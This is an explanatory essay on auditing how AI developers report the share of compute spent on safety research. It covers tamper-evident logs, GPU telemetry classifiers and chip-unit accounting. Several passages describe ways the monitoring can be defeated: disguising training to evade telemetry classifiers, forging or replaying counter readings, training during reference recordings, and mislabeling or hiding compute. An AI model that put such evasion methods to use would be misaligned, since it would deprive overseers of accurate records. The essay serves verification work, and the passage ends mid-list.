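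To check one job in a simple hash chain of a million records, an auditor must recalculate a large part of the chain. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described a log that arranges its hashes as a tree, in which each hash combines the two below it. An auditor needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that a job belongs to a log of a million, and doesn't need to see the other jobs. This suits a developer that is willing to show an auditor selected records but not its whole research programme.

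### Labels that were false from the start

If the researcher in the example had labeled the capability run as safety when she submitted it, record 2 would have had the hash 56 from the beginning, record 3 would have had 86, and the company would have sent 86 to the auditor. Every later check would have matched. The chain can prove only that the label is the same as it was when the company sent the hash.

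A label that was false at submission leaves no edit in any change log, so the auditor has to look for a conflict between the label and the job's script, code, model and data. Reading a sample of the labeled jobs will turn up some conflicts, and machine measurements may suggest others. Dean and Larsen would have companies log the code and datasets for every research job, but their illustrative database shows that names alone may not reveal a job's purpose. One entry is a program called "evals.py" running on data called "rl-envs-v2". The program's name suggests a test, but the data's name suggests practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and a company could use the results to train its next model.

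In November 2026 Dean and Larsen published a supplement to their design on ways to defeat it. In their diagram of the system, five of the seven attacks occur where the company's logging software turns work on the chips into database entries. The other two, using external compute (attack 5) and misclassifying capabilities compute (attack 7), occur between the database and the public disclosure.

Dean and Larsen single these two out because both can happen without explicit deception. A team under pressure to increase its safety share may choose projects near the boundary of what counts as safety, describe them in safety terms and believe the description. They call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to raise it.

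Rules that limit other kinds of work would give developers an incentive to exploit other labels. One option from the AI Futures Project is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. Running a model to produce training data for its successor is also inference. If the rule didn't distinguish customers' requests from the company's own, a developer could keep improving its models while accurately labeling the work as inference.

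### Compute that never enters the total

External compute is harder to find than a bad label because the company's scheduler has no record of it. Lifland gives the example of a company that uses other developers' publicly available models for its own AI research. Suppose a developer uses 100 million GPU-hours of its own chips for research, 6 million of them for safety. It also pays a competitor for coding agents that use 20 million GPU-hours on the competitor's chips, all for capability work. Its reported safety share is 6 percent, but it would be 5 percent if the purchased compute were included.

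The competitor's disclosure correctly lists those 20 million hours as serving customers. Both companies could pass an audit of their own chips without either reporting the hours as research. An auditor can find evidence of the hours in the buyer's payments to other AI developers, using the same search that turns up stray cloud accounts. The invoices usually state tokens or dollars, so converting them to GPU-hours requires an estimate from the seller.

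Lifland also describes how a company's researchers could send their work through the models it sells to customers, so that the computing counts as customer use. To detect this, an auditor would need to match the accounts and payment details of large customers against the company's staff, contractors and affiliates.

A company can also mislabel compute in use as idle. Dean and Larsen count spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use as idle, and under their method the company estimates the amount. If the company in their example disclosure wrongly recorded 10 points of its capabilities research as idle, research with minimal effect on capabilities would rise from 5.9 percent of all research compute (4 out of 68) to 6.9 percent (4 out of 58). Power readings from the supposedly idle racks would be the obvious check.

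Dean and Larsen conclude that their baseline method is "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown", because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They recommend that companies state explicitly in each disclosure that they did not use outside compute or misclassify work in these ways, and that they publish it where false statements can be punished. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires from large AI developers, then move to financial filings or a new law with real penalties. The risk of personal liability would give a chief executive and board a reason to look for bad labels themselves. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that this would not stop executives who are willing to lie, or staff who hide their actions from the leadership.

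In a second supplement, they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat, though they say they are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal. If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's compute, that error would be tolerable for checking whether capabilities research had fallen from 64 percent to 20 percent. It would be too large to confirm a safety share of 4 percent, because the error could be larger than the share.

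## What machine measurements can reveal about a job's purpose

To check a job's label, an auditor needs evidence from a source other than the person who submitted the job. Telemetry is the obvious candidate, because the label does not affect how a chip draws power or moves data.

### What the machines measure

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters that monitoring software can read while a job runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine that every Nvidia GPU from the Pascal generation onwards has. Two give the percentage of time that the processor and its memory were busy. Five give the memory in use, the power draw, the temperature, and the processor and memory speeds. The last two measure the data flowing in and out over the link between the chip and its server. Reading all nine once a second doesn't measurably slow the job, whereas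 one method that collects finer detail adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time.

These readings don't contain the program's code, the model or the data, so a developer should find them easier to hand over than its research files. Auditors can still use them to tell kinds of work apart, because training a model takes steps that running it does not. For each batch of text in training, a forward pass produces predictions, a backward pass works out how each of the model's internal numbers should change to improve the predictions, and an optimizer update makes the changes. Answering a customer needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari put the computing in a backward pass at about twice that of a forward pass, so training should use roughly three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text.

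Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update leaves the clearest trace of the three phases. Memory speed probably limits this phase more than arithmetic does, so the chip's power draw dips briefly with every update.

Traffic between machines also differs, because chips that train one model on different batches of data have to keep sharing their results, while chips that answer unrelated customers do not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that advances in distributed training may make this test ineffective. The same report describes large numbers of chips speeding up or slowing down together when a training run starts or saves a copy of the model. During the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, these shifts changed a data centre's power consumption by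 tens of megawatts.

### Experiments that sort jobs by their readings

The earlier work on this was meant to help operators of shared clusters match jobs to hardware, not to inform AI governance. For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran common neural networks for images, language and graph data, recorded seven readings from each GPU, and tested whether a program could tell from about one minute of readings which of 26 networks a job was training. The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right 93 percent of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job. With the first minute, no method did better than about 83 percent, probably because most jobs begin with similar data loading and preparation.

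The 93 percent figure may be slightly too high, because recordings of the same job could have ended up in both the training and test sets. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings. Identifying the network would also be less useful at a language-model developer, where most large jobs run variations of a single design.

Three studies in 2026 had a purpose closer to an auditor's, which was to find out whether a chip is training a model when its operator says it isn't. Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's built-in counters. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, so that they did not depend on the operator's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but gave his detector no examples of training. He recorded the operator's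 declared work, which was answering requests and sitting idle, and flagged anything that looked different.

| Study | Measurements | Data | Categories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 7 GPU readings over a minute | 3,430 training jobs on one cluster | 26 neural networks | 93% correct at best |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 9 GPU readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on 9 GPU models | Training or not | 98.2% correct |
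| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, 10 million samples a second | 930 five-second recordings on one GPU | Training, inference, non-AI work | 97% correct |
| Kimpson | Current, about 200,000 samples a second | 23.4 hours on one GPU | Declared or undeclared work | At least 99.9% of training flagged |

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Gargiulo and Kulp's 97 percent is for language models absent from the classifier's training examples. That test is hard, and it is relevant because a developer's newest model will also be new to an auditor. Rahman and Tajdari ran a similar test on hardware, which matters for a company with several generations of chips. Their classifier, trained on eight GPU models, was right at least 99.4 percent of the time on the ninth.

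Kimpson's approach would be awkward to use on a research cluster. The reference recordings have to include every kind of declared work, and when he left out one ordinary phase of answering requests, the detector flagged all the work in that phase. With a reference made from about four minutes of one session, the detector also flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. A fleet that only serves customers might be regular enough for this approach, but the detector would constantly flag the work of a research team that writes new experiments every week.

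### When the operator tries to mislead

Tang and colleagues had no reason to test their method against a dishonest operator, but all three 2026 studies did. Rahman and Tajdari disguised training using 20 families of methods over five rounds, improving the classifier after each one. When they tested it on each family after training it on the others, it was right about 92 percent of the time on average. Its accuracy was lowest, down to 43 percent, on disguises designed by someone who had studied its inner workings. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it.

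Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises and caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth got past the classifier in up to half of the recordings for some models, until they added a rule that detects the power dip during the optimizer update, which brought detection back to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. That would matter to a developer in a race, but might not matter to one that only wanted to relabel a small experiment.

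Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training among ordinary requests, and his monitor caught every one, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But he did not adapt his disguises to the detector, and he found a serious weakness in the reference recordings. If the operator trains a model while the auditor is recording "normal" work, the monitor can treat training as normal and miss it later. Kimpson therefore wants the verifier to control the recording session and regularly test the monitor with known training that closely resembles the work it is supposed to catch.

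A more basic problem with the built-in counters is that software under the operator's control reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator could invent the readings, or replay those of a permitted job while running a different one, and a better classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results for a company running its own hardware hold only if the chips have tamper-resistant readings, signed before they leave the machine. An outside probe avoids this problem but needs physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site.

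How much forged readings matter depends on what the audit is for. Under a treaty that banned training, they would be the first concern. But a company that wants the share of its compute used for safety to look better can far more easily describe its projects generously, and many people who would do that would balk at faking sensor data.

All of these experiments are also small compared with a real developer's operations. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters on one GPU, and the largest machine in Rahman and Tajdari's study had eight GPUs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole data centre with one dominant workload over a background of smaller training runs, but its power traces come from a mathematical model. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses power to set an upper limit on how much hidden computation could have taken place. This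 would help an auditor check whether the total is complete, but it does not address what type of work the chips were doing.

### Identical readings for different purposes

Every category in these experiments is a kind of computation. None of the studies included a test of separating safety work from capability work, and there is good reason to think that these kinds of measurements could not do it.

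If two teams each fine-tune the same model on 64 GPUs, one to make it refuse to help with weapons and the other to make it write better code, their power traces should be practically indistinguishable. Both jobs repeat the same forward pass, backward pass and update on batches of the same size. Interpretability research is also hard to identify. An interpretability researcher who runs a model over a million documents and saves its internal activity is doing inference, and so is a colleague who runs it over the same documents to produce training data for the next model. If the researcher then trains a small second model to interpret the saved activity, that part of the project will look like training.

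The readings depend little on a job's results. In one of Kimpson's runs, training discarded every update, so the model never improved, but the detector flagged all of it, just as it flagged real training.

Telemetry is still useful when a job's label implies a measurable pattern of hardware use. A company might say that 5 million of its 6 million safety GPU-hours were evaluations, which consist mostly of inference. If the readings show that 2 million of those hours were training, the auditor can ask why. The explanation may be innocent, because some safety evaluations train a model to find out whether dangerous skills can be drawn out of it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of non-training work as training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 150,000 of 5 million hours of evaluations that involved no training. An auditor should therefore look for long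 unbroken stretches of training in a job and ignore scattered flags.

### Evidence of what a job was for

Telling the two 64-GPU jobs apart requires looking at their inputs and outputs. The table lists the main evidence, most of which a developer already has in some form.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Code | What the program does and which score it tries to raise | One training program can serve many purposes |
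| Datasets | Often the clearest difference between two similar runs | The auditor may have to open the data, because names are vague |
| Model used | Whether the job ran on the newest model or an old one | Safety tests need the newest model too |
| Project documents | The aim, ideally written before the job started | The people who wrote them wanted the compute |
| Outputs | Whether a later model or product used the results | The use may come after the reporting period |

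The datasets would probably be enough to tell the two example jobs apart, since one contains dangerous requests with refusals and the other contains programming problems. Harder cases depend on how the company uses the outputs. If a team trains a model on "honesty" data and the company then builds its next product on that model, the run did more than answer a research question, however the team described it in the project proposal.

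Dean and Larsen propose that companies record some of this automatically. When a job runs a model, the log would include the model, the number of tokens, the transcript (unless the company has agreed not to keep it) and whether the output feeds into training. For research jobs, the log would not record whether the results fed into training. A model saved at the end of a safety experiment could therefore become the starting point for a commercial model without any change to the experiment's entry. An auditor could search later training jobs for the saved file, but there may be no file to find if the teams shared only an idea, such as a training method that a safety researcher explained to a colleague.

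### Sorting jobs with AI and people

A large developer runs too many jobs for people to read the evidence on each one. Dean and Larsen propose combining AI and human classification. An AI model could read the code, data descriptions and project documents for every job and suggest a category, while people review the few large jobs that use most of the compute and any with conflicting evidence. Dean and Larsen also propose publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects not classified as capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute, so that outsiders could dispute the classifications.

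There appears to be no published measurement of how well the AI and the human reviewers would agree on jobs at an AI developer. Dean and Larsen did not get their 6 percent error estimate from a trial. The telemetry experiments could count mistakes because the researchers started every job themselves and knew which ones were training. Nobody has a list of correct purposes to check a classifier against, so the best available test is whether people who classify the same jobs separately reach the same answers.

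A high agreement rate between reviewers could mean little, because most research compute goes to capabilities. If two reviewers each sort 200 jobs and each label 20 of them safety, they could agree on 180 jobs, or 90 percent, while labeling only 10 of the same jobs safety. Chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, would be 0.44, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An auditor should also weight the comparison by GPU-hours, since one disputed training run can use more compute than a thousand small tests.

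If the company's own AI model sorts the jobs, researchers will learn which descriptions it accepts as safety work, much as Rahman and Tajdari's evaders improved once they knew how the classifier worked. The auditor could run a different model on the same evidence and examine the jobs that the two models classify differently.

### Westover and Sheffield's definition

Reviewers can agree reliably only if they share a rule. Westover and Sheffield (2026) proposed one in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, published on the online forum LessWrong. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, through a law or voluntary commitments, and they judge a definition by how well it serves that aim.

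They set three tests for a definition of "capabilities activities". A large cut in the compute spent on these activities should slow AI progress a lot. That should remain true when companies change or redescribe their work to escape the category. The definition should also be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity helps capabilities. This last distinction is useful for auditors, because experts who disagree about whether interpretability research will make models stronger should still be able to decide quickly which side of a written line a project falls on.

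A definition that counted everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would pass all three tests. Westover and Sheffield reject this because they want companies to be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and because access for outside customers spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They leave some work out of the capabilities total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If the distinction proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping one or both exemptions. Without the safety exemption, the definition could still support a limit on capabilities compute, but it could not be used to calculate a safety share, because the capabilities total would include the safety work.

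In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield say they would much rather count some work that does not speed up AI progress as capabilities than leave out work that does. Dean and Larsen's rule for mixed work leans the same way, as does Anthropic's choice to call its own safety estimate conservative. Larsen commented on a draft of Westover and Sheffield's post, so those two sources are not fully independent. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, so there is no need to argue over small experiments.

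This definition undercounts safety work, because safety research that also makes models more useful counts as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield accept this, saying that their definition is not meant to measure whether an activity will actually improve capabilities, because the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to do that. Under a limit on AI progress, counting a safety project as capabilities takes some compute away from useful research, while counting capabilities work as safety could let a company carry on much as before under new project names.

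The burden could still be larger than it sounds. If a company may use only 20 million GPU-hours for capabilities and its mixed safety projects need 6 million of them, those projects compete with the experiments that will make its next product better, and managers under commercial pressure will be tempted to cut the mixed projects first. Westover and Sheffield's best answer is probably that much of the mixed work, such as training models to follow instructions, is commercially useful enough that companies would keep it. That is less convincing for projects whose benefit to capabilities is small or accidental, which the rule treats the same way.

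## GPU-hours, FLOP or dollars

Even when reviewers agree on the purpose of every job, the company has to add up jobs that ran on different chips. It can measure them in GPU-hours, FLOP or dollars, and the choice can change the safety share as much as a dispute over labels would. In the invented week below, correct calculations for the same jobs give a safety share of 20 percent by one measure and 6.6 percent by another.

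### One week, six answers

The company in this example has two kinds of Nvidia chip, the A100 and its faster successor, the H100. Its records for the week, sorted by purpose, contain these totals:

| | A100-hours | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Safety jobs | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| All other jobs | 240,000 | 560,000 |
| All scheduled jobs | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Idle | 0 | 250,000 |

A week has 168 hours, so the company holds about 2,400 A100s and 5,100 H100s. Safety jobs take 40 percent of the A100 time and about 7 percent of the H100 time that jobs use. That could happen without ill will if the teams training the largest models get the new chips and everyone else uses the old ones.

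The other units need some assumptions. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second and an H100 989 trillion. The illustrative prices are $1.00 an hour for an A100 and $2.50 for an H100. Safety jobs run at 20 percent of the chips' rated speed and all other jobs at 40 percent.

| Measure | Safety work | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, scheduled jobs | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 20% |
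| GPU-hours, with idle chips | 200,000 | 1,250,000 | 16% |
| Dollars, scheduled jobs | $260,000 | $1,900,000 | 13.7% |
| H100-equivalent hours, scheduled jobs | 90,475 | 726,188 | 12.5% |
| Dollars, whole bill | $260,000 | $2,525,000 | 10.3% |
| FLOP performed | 6.4 × 10^22 | 9.7 × 10^23 | 6.6% |

### GPU-hours

GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours a job held them, come directly from the scheduler log. Here the safety share is 200,000 of 1,000,000 GPU-hours, or 20 percent, and adding the 250,000 idle hours to the total lowers it to 16 percent. A cloud bill, or the supplier's invoice if the company owns its chips, can support the total but not the split between teams.

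GPU-hours are the easiest unit to recalculate, because the auditor needs no figure for speed, price or utilization. But an hour on an A100 counts the same as an hour on an H100. This company would comply with a law that required 20 percent of GPU-hours for safety. If the law required 20 percent of H100-equivalent hours, the company would have to move about 55,000 H100-hours from other work to safety, roughly 330 H100s running all week.

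A company could therefore meet a GPU-hour quota by giving its safety teams the chips that other teams don't want. Its reported share could stay at 20 percent for years while those chips fell further behind the rest of the fleet. Weighting all chips equally is sometimes fair, though, because an old chip can be nearly as useful as a new one for small experiments. In those cases, counting it as a third of a new one would understate what the researchers received.

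### Rated FLOP and H100-equivalents

Rated FLOP is the arithmetic the chips could have done at full speed. The company multiplies each chip's rated speed by the number of chips and the seconds they were held. For the safety jobs, the A100s come to 160,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 312 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The H100s come to 40,000 × 3,600 × 989 trillion, or 1.4 × 10^23. The total is 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP out of 2.6 × 10^24 for all scheduled jobs, about 12.5 percent.

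Numbers this large are hard to read, so people often convert them to H100-equivalent hours. By rated speed, one A100 is 312/989, or about 0.32, of an H100. The safety jobs therefore used 160,000 × 312/989 + 40,000 = 90,475 H100-equivalent hours, and all scheduled jobs used 726,188. The safety share is the same as in rated FLOP because the conversion divides both totals by the rated speed of an H100.

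Manufacturers publish chip speeds, but the chip type can be harder to establish. A Slurm record may show only that a job had 104 GPUs, so the company has to work out which kind from the servers the job ran on. For rented machines, an auditor can check the result against the server types on the cloud bill.

A chip's rated speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. A chip can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. The 312 and 989 trillion in the example are both 16-bit speeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates the compute of leading developers, defines H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed. That speed is 1,979 trillion for the H100 and 624 trillion for the A100, so the ratio between the two chips barely changes.

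Mixing the two precisions lowers the safety share from 12.5 to 9.8 percent, because dividing the A100's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed makes each A100 worth 0.16 of an H100. Rounding matters much less. The European Commission uses 300 trillion FLOP per second for the A100 in its worked example, which would give 12.3 percent.

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal would have each company convert all its compute into a single unit. They suggest H100-equivalents, also calling the result "quality-adjusted GPU-hours", and include an appendix on how to combine different chips. On Epoch AI's scale, each GPU in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems counts as 2.53 H100s, and Amazon's Trainium2 chip counts as about 0.66. One research job in Dean and Larsen's illustrative database used 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200s, which would be about 243,000 H100-equivalent hours. The company would publish its conversion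 ratios with every disclosure, so it could not quietly change the weight of one chip between reports.

A chip's usefulness depends on more than its rated speed. Zakaria, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, also uses rated speed to count H100-equivalents, for lack of a better measure, but warns that memory size, memory access speed and software are critical too. As an alternative for inference, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

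Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by the new index, while rated capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips may therefore outperform older ones at inference by more than their ratings suggest, and many safety evaluations are inference. If an A100 were worth only 0.2 of an H100 for inference (an invented figure), the safety share in the example would be 10.6 percent. No single ratio suits both training and inference, so a company that wants comparable figures should choose one set of ratios and keep using it.

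### FLOP performed

The FLOP a job performed is its rated FLOP multiplied by utilization, the fraction of rated speed its chips reached. In the example, the safety jobs had a rated 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP and performed 20 percent of it, about 6.4 × 10^22. The other jobs had a rated 2.26 × 10^24 FLOP and performed 40 percent of it, about 9.1 × 10^23. The safety jobs' share of the combined 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP is 6.6 percent.

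Utilization comes from telemetry or from the training program's speed measurements, so an outsider can confirm it only with a probe or signed readings. Engineers also use "utilization" to mean different things, as the two readings of the Shanghai laboratory's chips showed. Language model training typically runs at 20 to 60 percent of the chips' rated speed, so a company that instead put a busy-time reading of nearly 100 percent into the formula could more than double its FLOP count.

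A second article on China's compute, Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, shows how much an estimate can depend on this one input. Corvino estimated that the country's AI work needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then divided by 20 percent to allow for chips in reserve, in transit or between runs, which gave 2.8 million. He thought the fleet-wide figure could be from 10 to 30 percent, which would imply 5.6 million chips at the low end and 1.9 million at the high end. A developer can measure its own fleet far better than an outsider can guess at a country's, but an auditor who can't test that measurement is left with a similar range.

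FLOP performed is also a poor measure of how much a company commits to safety, because slow jobs such as evaluations still prevent other teams from using the chips they run on. If engineers doubled the speed of the safety jobs, the safety share in the example would rise from 6.6 to 12.5 percent without the company providing any more chips. A team could also raise its share by running pointless arithmetic.

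### How regulators count FLOP

Regulators use FLOP mainly to decide which AI models their rules cover. EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a company can contest this classification. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission raised from 10^22 after a public consultation, helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

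The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate the figure. The hardware method calculates the FLOP performed, as described above. For an image model that took 200,000 A100-hours to train, the Commission assumes 300 trillion operations a second and 50 percent utilization, which comes to about 10^23 FLOP. A company with several kinds of chip uses their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each.

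The other method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

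An auditor of a safety share could check one method against the other. Suppose the company's log lists a training run of 300,000 H100-hours at a reported 40 percent utilization, which is about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the team's records describe a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, the estimate from parameters and tokens is also 4.3 × 10^23. If the records show only 1.8 trillion tokens, either the chips ran at half the reported speed or half the hours went to something else. This check works for large training runs, where it would catch the largest errors. It helps little with evaluations or interpretability, and the simple formula overstates the compute of models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

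The European Commission accepts any method that the company believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the estimate, as long as the company documents its assumptions. That margin is reasonable for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the next lower threshold is a hundred times smaller, but it is far too loose for a safety share. If the company's figures for safety FLOP and for all other FLOP were each off by 30 percent in opposite directions, a reported safety share of 12.5 percent could really be anything from 7 to 21 percent. An error that affects both figures equally, such as a peak speed that is too high for every chip, leaves the share unchanged.

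Companies also can't use the training compute figure they prepare for the EU as the total when calculating the share of compute used for safety. The Commission does not require them to count evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or exploratory research done only to learn something. Much safety work is of these kinds, and so is a good deal of capability research. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests counts as training because it changes the model's parameters, but testing whether the model then refuses does not.

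The Commission's rule on precision could also distort a share, because it counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. In the example, if the other teams switched all their H100 jobs to 8-bit numbers and the safety teams did not, safety's share of rated FLOP would fall from 12.5 to 7 percent, although no team's chips or hours would change.

American legislation has combined FLOP thresholds with dollar thresholds. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models above the same FLOP threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. It would have calculated that cost from average market prices for cloud computing when training began, regardless of what the developer paid.

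### Dollars

To state the share in dollars, a company multiplies chip-hours by the hourly price. The safety jobs cost 160,000 × $1.00 + 40,000 × $2.50 = $260,000. All scheduled jobs cost $400,000 + $1,500,000 = $1.9 million, so the share is 13.7 percent. Including the $625,000 cost of idle H100s lowers the share to 10.3 percent.

The 13.7 percent is higher than the 12.5 percent in H100-equivalents because the safety teams' older A100s provide less computing per dollar at these prices. A dollar buys an hour of computing at 312 trillion operations a second on an A100 and 396 trillion on an H100. Epoch AI measures performance per dollar across the market by dividing the rated performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them. Nvidia accounted for most spending from 2023 to 2025, so its higher prices dominate the average. Using that average to convert a developer's spending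 into compute would probably underestimate the compute of a company that relies on cheaper chips from Google or Amazon.

Prices also change. According to Epoch AI, the cost of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30 percent that year. If the H100s in the example went up by 30 percent and the A100s stayed at their old price, safety's share of scheduled spending would drop from 13.7 to 12.3 percent even if the work stayed the same. Discounts can have a larger effect. If a cloud provider donated all the A100 time, safety's share would be 6.7 percent.

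Dollars have the best outside records. A cloud provider knows what it charged, and a listed company's accountants already audit the total. Some developers' accounts also separate spending on research from spending on serving customers. Epoch AI compiled these breakdowns from press reports for Anthropic and from stock-market documents for Minimax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in January 2026.

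| Developer and period | Research compute | Compute for serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI doesn't list safety separately, but an auditor could use research totals like these to check the total behind a claimed safety share. A company that claimed 6 percent of its research compute went to safety should be able to reconcile the GPU-hours in that total with the research spending in its accounts.

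Estimates of compute from spending and from electrical power will match only roughly. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 as 1.74 million H100-equivalents from the power of its data centres and 1.64 million from its cloud spending. For the end of 2024, the same methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, the second nearly a third higher. Anthropic's figures disagree by more. Its reported cloud spending for 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, but OpenAI, in a memo to its investors, put Anthropic's data-centre power at about three-quarters of its own. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, that it may pay less for its chips, or that the two sets of figures may measure different things.

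Accounting rules can also change the total. Anthropic pays for the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to its models, so that compute appears among its costs. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute behind Microsoft's equivalent service. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding such services could change either company's total by 10 to 25 percent. Two companies with the same safety work and the same customers could therefore report different safety shares of total compute, measured in dollars, because their contracts differ.

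### Which unit for which purpose

GPU-hours, listed by chip type, are the best unit for checking whether a safety team received the chips it was promised. The scheduler log records them, and a cloud provider or chip supplier can confirm the total. Comparisons between companies or across years require converting GPU-hours to H100-equivalents at published ratios, because otherwise an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. The conversion gives the auditor only two more things to check, the chip types and the ratios.

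FLOP performed is the right unit for a legal limit on a single training run, because the law concerns the amount of arithmetic used to train the model, and an auditor can estimate that amount in two ways. It would be hard to justify as the unit for safety's share of compute, because it depends on utilization readings that the company controls and falls when safety jobs run inefficiently.

Dollars are most useful for checking that the total is complete, because payment records also cover AI services bought from competitors and rented machines that never reported to the scheduler. Dollars would also work for measuring compute that a company has ordered but not yet received. Such compute is part of the reason OpenAI's 2023 total is disputed.

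Whichever unit a company chooses, its report should include the hours for each type of chip, as in the first table of the example. Very different mixes of chips can produce the same converted figure. The 90,475 H100-equivalent hours could be the mixture in the example, 90,475 hours on H100s, or about 287,000 hours on A100s. Publishing the conversion ratio, as Dean and Larsen recommend, shows how the company weighted each chip but not how many hours it had of each. With both the ratio and the hours, a reader who prefers another ratio or price can recalculate the share.

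Developers rarely publish this kind of detail. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* searched model descriptions, code pages and papers for the training hardware of the platform's 4,000 most-downloaded models as of early May 2026, and found that the hardware varied widely and was sparsely disclosed. Those are open models, whose developers have less to hide than the companies making safety claims. A large developer may regard its mix of chips as a trade secret, although Epoch AI already estimates much of it from power figures, chip sales and press reports. A company that still refused to publish its mix could show the auditor its hours by chip type and publish the safety share in GPU-hours, H100-equivalents and dollars. Readers would then see how much the share depends on the unit, but they would have to trust the auditor's conversion.

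## How an audit could run from the chip inventory to the published share

An auditor who starts from a published percentage will mostly see the records the company used to calculate it. Starting from the chips is safer, because a chip leaves records with outsiders such as the seller, the cloud provider and the electricity supplier. For example, the company in the invented week, with its A100s and H100s, claims that safety jobs used 200,000 of its 1,000,000 scheduled GPU-hours, or 20 percent.

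### Fixing the claim before the week begins

That company's records gave six correct safety shares between 6.6 and 20 percent, so the auditor needs the definition and the unit in writing before anyone sees the totals. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) makes a similar point about the cost and compute thresholds in AI laws, where ambiguous accounting could create loopholes. It proposes seven principles meant to leave less room for gaming, work the same way across companies, and avoid discouraging responsible efforts to reduce risk. The last aim matters for a safety share too, because if the rule counted the monitoring of dangerous experiments as capability work, a company under a cap on capability compute could gain by monitoring less.

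The written claim for this week might contain five rules:

- The safety share is the GPU-hours of projects on an attached list, divided by the GPU-hours of all scheduled jobs.
- The week runs from midnight on Monday to midnight the next Monday, in one time zone.
- Every attempt at a restarted job counts, and a job that crosses either midnight counts only for its hours inside the week.
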